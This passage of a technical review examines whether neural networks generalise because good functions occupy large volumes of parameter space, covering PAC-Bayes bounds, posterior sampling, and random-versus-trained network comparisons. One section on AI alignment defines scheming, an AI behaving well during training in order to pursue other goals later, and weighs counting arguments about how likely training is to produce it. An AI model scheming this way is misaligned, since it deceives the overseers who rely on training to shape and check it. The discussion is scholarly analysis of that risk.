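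Some evidence supports that step. The correlation held for five optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient descent on the full training set, without the noise from random batches, generalised about as well as SGD, so the noise is unlikely to be the main source of the bias. But when two causes favour the same functions, we can't tell them apart from a correlation. Changing the prior while keeping the training method fixed is a better test. In the Boolean experiments with tanh networks, which come close to this test, weakening the prior's bias raised the error.

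The comparison also covers only the most probable functions. A million runs can't measure probabilities far below 10^−6, and the average posterior probability is 10^−30. Mingard and colleagues used EP to estimate the posterior for functions with 0 to 100 errors, and found that probability falls roughly exponentially with the number of errors. They can only conjecture that SGD follows the same curve.

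The small test sets matter less for the correlation than for the bound. A second, separate set of 100 images gave a similar correlation, and larger sets should too if errors on different images are nearly independent. For a trained network, however, the bound contains the extra term KL(Q||posterior), where Q is the distribution over functions that training produces. Grouping functions by their labels on 100 images can only lower this divergence, because it hides any differences on other images. Agreement on those labels therefore doesn't limit how large the term can be, so the bound is still not a guarantee for trained networks.

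Another objection is that the experiments use a Gaussian process to approximate the posterior of a real network. Mingard and colleagues chose layers that were wide relative to the input to keep the approximation good. They also tested the seven-input Boolean network without the approximation, using guess and check with 10^10 draws and 32 training inputs. The resulting probabilities were similar in size to those from SGD. With cross-entropy, the most likely function was about twice as probable under SGD as under the posterior. EP, however, greatly underestimated the probabilities for the more complex targets. All the targets were fairly simple, because random sampling would never have found more complex ones.

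In the infinite-width limit, the network also can't learn features. Its kernel is fixed before training, whereas the hidden layers of a finite network can learn to respond to patterns that are useful for the task. Mingard and colleagues reply that Gaussian processes and trained networks usually reach similar accuracy on standard image data, so the limit may be enough to explain why networks generalise at all. This is reasonable for MNIST, where a fixed kernel already classifies more than 98% of the test images correctly. But if a fixed kernel did badly on a task and a trained network did well, the Gaussian-process posterior could not explain the difference, although the finite network's posterior still might.

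### Why training might resemble sampling

For linear models, gradient descent can sample exactly from the posterior. Suppose a model with two random weights outputs w1x1 + w2x2, and we train it on the single example x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with target 1. The squared error is (w1 − 1)², so gradient descent moves w1 to 1 and leaves w2 at its random initial value. The posterior also has w1 = 1, with w2 distributed as in the prior, so the trained model is an exact posterior sample. Matthews and colleagues proved in 2017 that this holds for any linear regression when the initial weights are Gaussian. The argument also applies to training only the last layer of a network, since the output is linear in those weights, but it fails once the hidden layers change.

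A second argument comes from physics. If each step of gradient descent includes suitable random noise, the process eventually visits each parameter setting with probability proportional to e^(−loss/T), where T is a temperature set by the strength of the noise. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that for a two-layer network this distribution is a Bayesian posterior in which the assumed noise in the data has variance T/2 and the prior variance of the weights is T divided by the strength of weight decay. The prior here comes from weight decay, and the initial parameters eventually have no effect. This differs from most of the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who took their prior from the initial parameters and usually stopped training at the first epoch without errors.

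Ordinary SGD is also noisy, because each batch is a random sample. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), this noise has approximately the same effect if the steps are small, the batches are small compared with the training set, and the covariance of the noise changes slowly across parameter space. The temperature is then proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. That would fit the finding that quadrupling the step size cancelled the effect of quadrupling the batch size, although the experiment used Adam rather than SGD and stopped long before any equilibrium.

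*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* points out two problems with the equilibrium argument: reaching equilibrium may take far too long, and the distribution SGD produces is not Bayesian on small scales. The paper suggests that it may be enough for the optimiser to select among low-loss parameters reasonably fairly relative to the prior, which is a weaker condition.

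Mingard and colleagues likewise prefer an explanation that doesn't need equilibrium. A random search through RNA sequences tends to first reach the structures that many sequences fold into, and a network that stops at its first perfect fit may find large regions of parameter space for the same reason. This analogy gives no estimate of how closely trained networks should match the posterior.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, also try to describe how the results of SGD differ from the posterior. They observe that late in training, a network's parameters move more slowly than ordinary diffusion would predict. They model this as diffusion through a porous material, where the local shape of the loss determines which regions SGD can reach. In their theory, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior that gives extra weight to accessible regions.

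To test this, they trained many small networks on an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than an approximate posterior did. After the correction from their theory, the two distributions were almost identical, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But the correction has one free scale, which they chose by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD results, so some of the agreement comes from the fitting. The theory also assumes an approximate steady state and doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

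### Sampling the posterior of finite networks

Markov chain Monte Carlo offers a way to study the posterior without a Gaussian process. It takes random steps through the actual network's parameter space, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

Wenzel and colleagues used this method in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) and found that the posterior predicted worse than single networks trained with SGD. They averaged predictions over the posterior, which usually helps, so single draws would probably have done even worse. Cooling the posterior considerably improved predictions for ResNet-20, a residual network, on CIFAR-10. Cooling to temperature T raises every probability density to the power 1/T and rescales the result. At T = 0.1, a parameter setting that was e² (about 7) times as probable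 as another becomes e^20 (about 500 million) times as probable.

If the posterior of a real network is this poor, it can't explain why trained networks do well. But in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that their networks performed close to their best without cooling, and that cooling sometimes made them worse. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that needs more compute, with the full training set at every step. They attribute the earlier result largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

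Even these compute-intensive chains may not have converged. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared the separate chains that Izmailov and colleagues had run for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. On some types of corrupted image, the accuracy of the chains differed by up to 8%, far more than accuracy varied within a single chain. Chains that had fully explored the same posterior would have similar accuracy, so each seems to have covered a different part of it.

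The dispute also concerns a different posterior from the PAC-Bayes theorem's. The usual likelihood for a classifier allows for noisy labels, so its posterior can include networks that get some training examples wrong. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that standard Bayesian networks assume far more label noise than carefully labelled sets such as MNIST and CIFAR contain, and that cooling partly corrects this. The 0-1 likelihood assumes no noise, and Mingard and colleagues describe it as a low-temperature version of cross-entropy. Wenzel and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with a good posterior under the 0-1 likelihood, but it doesn't confirm one, because the Monte Carlo studies measured the accuracy of averaged predictions, not the probability of each function.

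### The result in debates about AI alignment

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2021 paper, presented its results to AI alignment researchers in 2020. In his summary, functions that generalise well fill large volumes of parameter space, and SGD finds each function with probability roughly proportional to the volume it fills.

One reader objected that SGD stops as soon as it enters the region of zero training error, while random sampling draws from the whole region. This matters less in high dimensions, because most of the volume lies near the boundary. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, 99.996% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius. Skalse added that training for longer, which should carry the network further inside the region, made little difference to the probabilities. He accepted that the match depends on how training starts, and that a network whose weights all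 start at zero would not behave like a posterior sample.

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised counting arguments about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. The counting argument is that many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks always overfit, since far more of the functions that fit the training data generalise badly than generalise well.

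Mingard and colleagues' data support this objection to counting functions equally. Of the 10^30 functions in the main experiment, a few tens accounted for 90% of the trained networks. But the data don't show that scheming is unlikely. If training follows volume, a counting argument can be restated in terms of volume, and nobody has measured how much volume schemers would occupy. Labels on 100 test digits also can't distinguish two networks that agree on familiar inputs and differ elsewhere, and that difference is the one that matters for scheming. The choice of optimiser may also matter for safety, since optimisers with the same posterior differed by a factor of 2.6 in MNIST error.

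## Random networks that fit the data compared with trained ones

Most comparisons between trained networks and the posterior have approximated the finite network with an infinitely wide one. Guess and check doesn't need this approximation, but it is practical only for very small training sets. For larger ones, researchers have used methods from statistical physics that can estimate volumes far too small for random sampling to find.

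### Guess and check with sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues repeatedly drew the weights of a small convolutional network uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fitted a small training set. They compared these random networks with networks trained by SGD from the same kind of starting point. Random and trained networks with similar normalised training loss had similar test accuracy. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that any bias of SGD is secondary.

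Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison with LeNet in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They used 16 MNIST images, eight of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7, and produced 2,000 networks that fit them with each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

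Rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change the labels these ReLU networks predict, so it affects SGD but not guess and check. If the weights are large, so are the outputs, and the cross-entropy loss is close to zero as soon as every label is right. The gradients then almost vanish and training effectively stops. With smaller weights, training continues and moves the decision boundary further from the training images.

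Peleg and Hein also took 500 networks found by guess and check and trained them with SGD. Their average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. These networks already fitted every training image, so the 0-1 posterior does not explain the improvement. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training at the first epoch without training errors, so their networks had little time to improve in this way.

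Random guessing would mislabel 50% of the test images in this task. Guess and check mislabels about 17%, and well-initialised SGD about 4%. The prior and the 16 labels therefore account for roughly 70% of SGD's improvement over guessing, but SGD still reduces the remaining error by a factor of more than four, which is too large an effect to call secondary.

### Normalised loss, width and depth

The disagreement also concerns how to compare networks of different sizes. If a network makes no training errors, scaling up its weights can bring its cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the raw loss is a poor measure of how well the network separates the classes. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights).

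Peleg and Hein object that this product also depends on the size of the layers. For example, a layer that passes on 100 values unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, although it amplifies nothing. Five such layers shrink the normalised output by a factor of 100,000, and with 400 values per layer the factor is 3.2 million.

Peleg and Hein instead divide by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, which relates the result to an image's distance from the decision boundary. With this normalisation, random networks at a fixed loss get worse as they get wider, whereas they improved under the Frobenius normalisation. Peleg and Hein therefore rely mainly on the average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

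The experiments used LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, with up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The LeNets for MNIST ranged from 269 to 43,746 parameters. Increasing width clearly improved the networks trained by SGD, but made little difference to the random ones or to the fraction of random draws that fitted the data, which is a direct estimate of P(S). Adding layers lowered P(S) and made random networks less accurate, while trained networks got worse or stayed about the same.

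The results for depth agree with the marginal-likelihood bound, since a lower P(S) went with a higher error. But P(S) hardly changed with width, so it cannot explain why wider trained networks did better.

Peleg and Hein extended guess and check to 128 images for the easy task of separating 0 from 7, and found the same trends. Coin tosses would match 128 given labels about once in 10^38 attempts, so finding even one fitting network by random draws is strong evidence that finite networks can give the true labels far more prior mass than the average labelling gets. This evidence does not rely on a Gaussian process.

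### The Wang-Landau algorithm

On harder tasks, guess and check spends nearly all its time on networks that don't fit the training data. An alternative is to estimate the density of states, g(A, Q), which is the volume of parameter space with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Physicists use this term for the number of arrangements of a system with a given energy, and call the logarithm of that number the entropy. When A is 100%, the value of Q with the largest g is the typical test accuracy of a random network that fits the training data.

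The physicists Wang and Landau published an algorithm for estimating such densities in 2001. It takes a random walk and steers it away from values it has already visited often. Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. They set the estimate of g to 1 everywhere and then repeated four steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
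2. Measure the training accuracy A′ and test accuracy Q′ of the new network.
3. Accept the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at e (about 2.718), and add one to the count of visits to that pair.

When every pair's visit count is close to the average (typically at least 80% of it), the algorithm resets the counts and replaces f with its square root.

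Suppose the current estimate of g is a thousand times larger for one pair of accuracies than for another. The walk always accepts a move from the first to the second, but accepts a move back only once in a thousand attempts. So as the estimate for a large region grows, the walk enters that region less often. The walk visits all regions equally often only when the estimates are proportional to the true volumes. Pakman and colleagues stopped after taking the square root of f 17 times, which reduced ln f from 1 to 2^−17.

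Every step requires testing the network on 10,000 images. The longest calculation took 645 hours, even though they split the range of accuracies between several walks, which ran in parallel and occasionally exchanged networks. To make the calculations feasible, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a range ten percentage points wide. These networks are enough to find the typical accuracy, but not to calculate P(S), which would require the total volume of all networks.

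### The high-entropy advantage

Changing a few weights at a time is inefficient for large networks with continuous weights. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the Wang-Landau method with molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms. They treated each parameter as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy, so all the parameters could move at once. They used ordinary Wang-Landau sampling for their smallest networks.

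At each level of training loss, they found the test performance with the highest entropy, meaning the largest volume, and compared it with the average over many training runs at the same loss. The training runs used Adam in the last row of the table and SGD in the others.

| Task | Parameters | Training examples | Result of the high-entropy networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on two spirals | 116 in the smallest network | 40 | much more accurate |
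| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | lower test loss |
| MNIST | 362 | 250 | more accurate at low training loss |
| CIFAR-10 | 43,604 | 2,500 | clearly better |
| Electronic properties of polymers | 38,501 | about 450 | slightly better or equal |
| Regression on spirals, widest network | over 1 million | 250 | about equal |

On MNIST, high-entropy networks had chance accuracy, about 10%, when the training loss was high. Their accuracy began to rise when the loss fell to about 0.37 and levelled off when the loss reached about 0.02. A typical network with a low training loss therefore generalises, even though most networks in the parameter space do not.

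In the regression task, the random networks' advantage over trained ones shrank as the hidden layers grew from 30 to 1,000 units, and then disappeared. Yang and colleagues found a similar trend in three other tasks.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), an earlier study of the spiral problem, also found high test accuracy in the largest volumes, and the accuracy increased with depth. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth on image tasks, so whether depth helps seems to depend on the task.

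Later work applied the approach to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted the training data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger high-entropy advantage in this setting. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise new, noisy data. High-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. Networks with similar test accuracy can therefore differ in how well they retain a task when trained on new data. This is another reason not to infer from similar test errors that training samples the posterior.

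### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues. They tested convolutional networks with binary weights on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using 30, 300 or 600 training images. The base network had 75,958 weights. A second had an extra convolutional layer, and a third had twice as many hidden units. For comparison, they trained the same networks with a method designed for binary weights, using either the full training set at every step (GD) or small batches (SGD).

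For the base network on MNIST, the typical random network that fitted 30 images had a test accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 58.7% with full-batch training. With 300 images the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives the advantage of training over random sampling in percentage points.

| Data and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
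|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All twelve gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight shrank and four grew. The four increases are no larger than the variation between training runs, so they may be noise. The smallest gap at 600 images was still 5.4 points.

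A gap in percentage points is also bound to shrink if both methods approach 100% accuracy. The relative advantage of training, measured by the ratio of error rates, didn't consistently shrink with more data. For the base network on MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as fully trained ones with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. With full-batch training, this ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

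The density curves also became narrower as the training set grew, so random networks that fit the data had more similar accuracy. For the base network with 600 MNIST images, nearly all of the volume is close to 75% accuracy. The trained networks had 88.5% accuracy, which is outside the range that Pakman and colleagues explored, so their curves don't show how rare such networks are.

### Does the amount of data explain the conflict?

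Pakman and colleagues argue that Peleg and Hein used too little data for the volume effect to appear, while Yang and colleagues worked in a "high sample regime". The sample sizes don't support this. Yang and colleagues found a high-entropy advantage with 40 points on the spiral and with 250 MNIST images. Pakman and colleagues used 300 MNIST images and found trained networks ahead by 6.5 to 16.6 points. The trained networks' lead shrinks with more data, so sample size can't explain why Yang and colleagues found the opposite result with fewer images.

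Network width may explain more of the conflict. Yang and colleagues used an MNIST network with 362 parameters, while Pakman and colleagues' networks had at least 75,958. Yang and colleagues also found that the high-entropy advantage shrank in wider networks, and Peleg and Hein found that SGD improved with width while guess and check did not. Both results imply that trained networks improve relative to randomly sampled ones as width increases. Pakman and colleagues' data support this weakly, since the gap was larger for the wider network than for the base network in eight of twelve comparisons.

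Peleg and Hein also showed that a very narrow LeNet can generalise well when trained with SGD on 400 images. With far fewer images, SGD does not find such good weights, although they exist. Another method could therefore improve on SGD more in a narrow network than in a wider one.

Another difference is that Yang and colleagues compare networks with the same training loss, while guess and check accepts any network that makes no training errors, however small its margin. Part of SGD's advantage in Peleg and Hein's experiments comes from reaching a larger margin, so a comparison at equal loss could remove some of that advantage, though probably not all of it. When Peleg and Hein stopped well-initialised SGD early, the trained networks had normalised losses similar to those of the random networks, but were still more accurate at the same loss.

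A decisive test would run all the methods on the same network and data, varying width, training-set size and loss threshold one at a time. The existing studies also differ in weight type, number of classes and optimiser.

The effect of width on random networks is also unsettled. In five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, doubling the width of the hidden layer raised typical accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Peleg and Hein found almost no change, and the width theorem for matrix factorisation predicts that wider networks do worse in that setting.

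### The volume around one trained network

The density of states covers all networks with a given accuracy. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose instead estimate the volume around one trained network, which is possible for much larger models. The neighbourhood they measure contains the surrounding networks whose output probabilities have an average KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats from the trained network's. Its local volume is the probability that random initial weights fall inside it.

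To estimate the volume, they choose random directions from the trained weights and measure how far they can go in each before the divergence exceeds the limit. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of this distance. With a million parameters, a direction whose distance is 1% longer counts about 10^4321 times as much. Rare directions with long distances therefore dominate the average, and a sample that misses them greatly underestimates the volume.

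Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m, so when two sampling schemes disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one. The true volume could still be much larger than either estimate.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). That is about 12 decimal digits, or 39 bits, per parameter, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store each one. Either the estimate is far too low or the trained weights lie in a region that the initial distribution makes very improbable. The estimate is not a realistic measure of how much information the model contains.

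Comparisons of local volume between networks may be more reliable than the absolute values. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and rewarded one for making mistakes on a separate "poison" set. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. It had the larger volume earlier in training, but the order changed at about 30,000 steps, when the loss on the poison set and the loss on ordinary validation images also diverged strongly.

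This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks trained on wrongly labelled attack sets compute functions with a lower prior probability. The result has the same weakness as evidence, because the poisoned network has to meet an additional requirement. That restricts its parameters further, which alone should make its volume smaller. The local volume also omits distant regions of parameter space where the network computes the same function.

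Fan and colleagues examined how the volumes of minima change with the amount of training data. They found that some sharp minima generalise well but have such small volumes that training is unlikely to find them when data are scarce. With more data, these minima become large relative to the others. This helps explain why more data improve generalisation, since each new example removes volume from functions that get it wrong. Because some sharp minima generalise well, the findings also weaken any simple link between flatness and low error.

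### Four claims with one name

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for different claims:

- Most of the volume that fits the training data has a low generalisation error.
- Random networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones.
- Trained networks generalise mainly because functions that generalise have more volume.
- Gradient descent tends to find flat minima because they have large volumes, and flat minima generalise well.

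Whether most of the fitting volume has a low error depends on the threshold. For the base network with 600 MNIST images, most of it does if low means under 30%, but not if low means under 20%. More data reduces the error, which was typically above 70% with 30 images.

In most of the image experiments with networks of ordinary width, random networks that fit the data do not match trained ones. Yang and colleagues' narrow networks are the main exception.

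The claim about why trained networks generalise needs evidence about training as well as volume. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two. For regions A and B of parameter space that both have low training loss,

ln (probability that training ends in A / probability that it ends in B) = ln (volume of A / volume of B) + ln (density in A / density in B).

Here a region's volume is its prior probability, and its density is the probability that training ends there divided by that volume. If region A has 10^100 times the volume of region B, but B has 10^20 times the density of A, training still ends in A 10^80 times as often as in B.

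In the strongest version of the hypothesis, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the density term is zero for regions with equal loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks. They prefer one in which the probability of reaching a whole low-loss region is proportional to its volume, although training may reach some parts of the region more often than others. They also endorse a weaker condition, that the volume term is larger than the density term for suitable choices of A and B.

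The choice of A and B matters. Peleg and Hein conclude from their 16-image experiments that functions as good as those found by SGD occupy a small part of the fitting volume. If A contains these functions and B contains the rest, the density term must outweigh the volume term. If B instead contains only interpolating functions that do no better than chance, volume may well favour A. Volume could therefore explain why training does better than chance without explaining why it does better than random sampling.

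Scherlis and Belrose did not measure the density term, but they suggest estimating the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, since that volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. Comparing it with the volume of the final region would test the hypothesis directly.

### Is the explanation circular?

Pakman and colleagues object more fundamentally that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation for explaining generalisation. If networks with an error below 1% make up 99% of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data, then a network drawn at random from that volume has, by definition, a 99% chance of an error below 1%. Saying that the network generalises because good solutions fill most of the volume only restates this.

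The restatement also needs the test labels, because without them you can't tell which part of the volume is good. In the two-input perceptron, for example, the answer depended on whether the target was OR or x1.

Pakman and colleagues regard simplicity bias as the better starting point, because one can measure the probability of simple functions under a network's prior without choosing a target. A simple target has a relatively large prior probability, so the finite-class argument behind guess and check guarantees a low error after enough examples. The large volume of good solutions is then a consequence of simplicity bias. Yang and colleagues explain their results similarly, since a simple solution needs fewer neurons and leaves the others free to vary, which increases its volume.

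Even with a simplicity bias, how well a network generalises still depends on the target. A network can generalise poorly even on a target with a short description, such as the pattern 1001. A complete explanation of generalisation must therefore also assume that real targets are simple in the particular sense that the network is biased towards.

Also, not every use of volume is circular. P(S) is a volume that depends only on the training set, and the PAC-Bayes theorem uses it to bound the error without test labels. The claim that training tends to find large regions isn't circular either, because experiments can contradict it. Peleg and Hein's experiments contradicted the strongest version of that claim.
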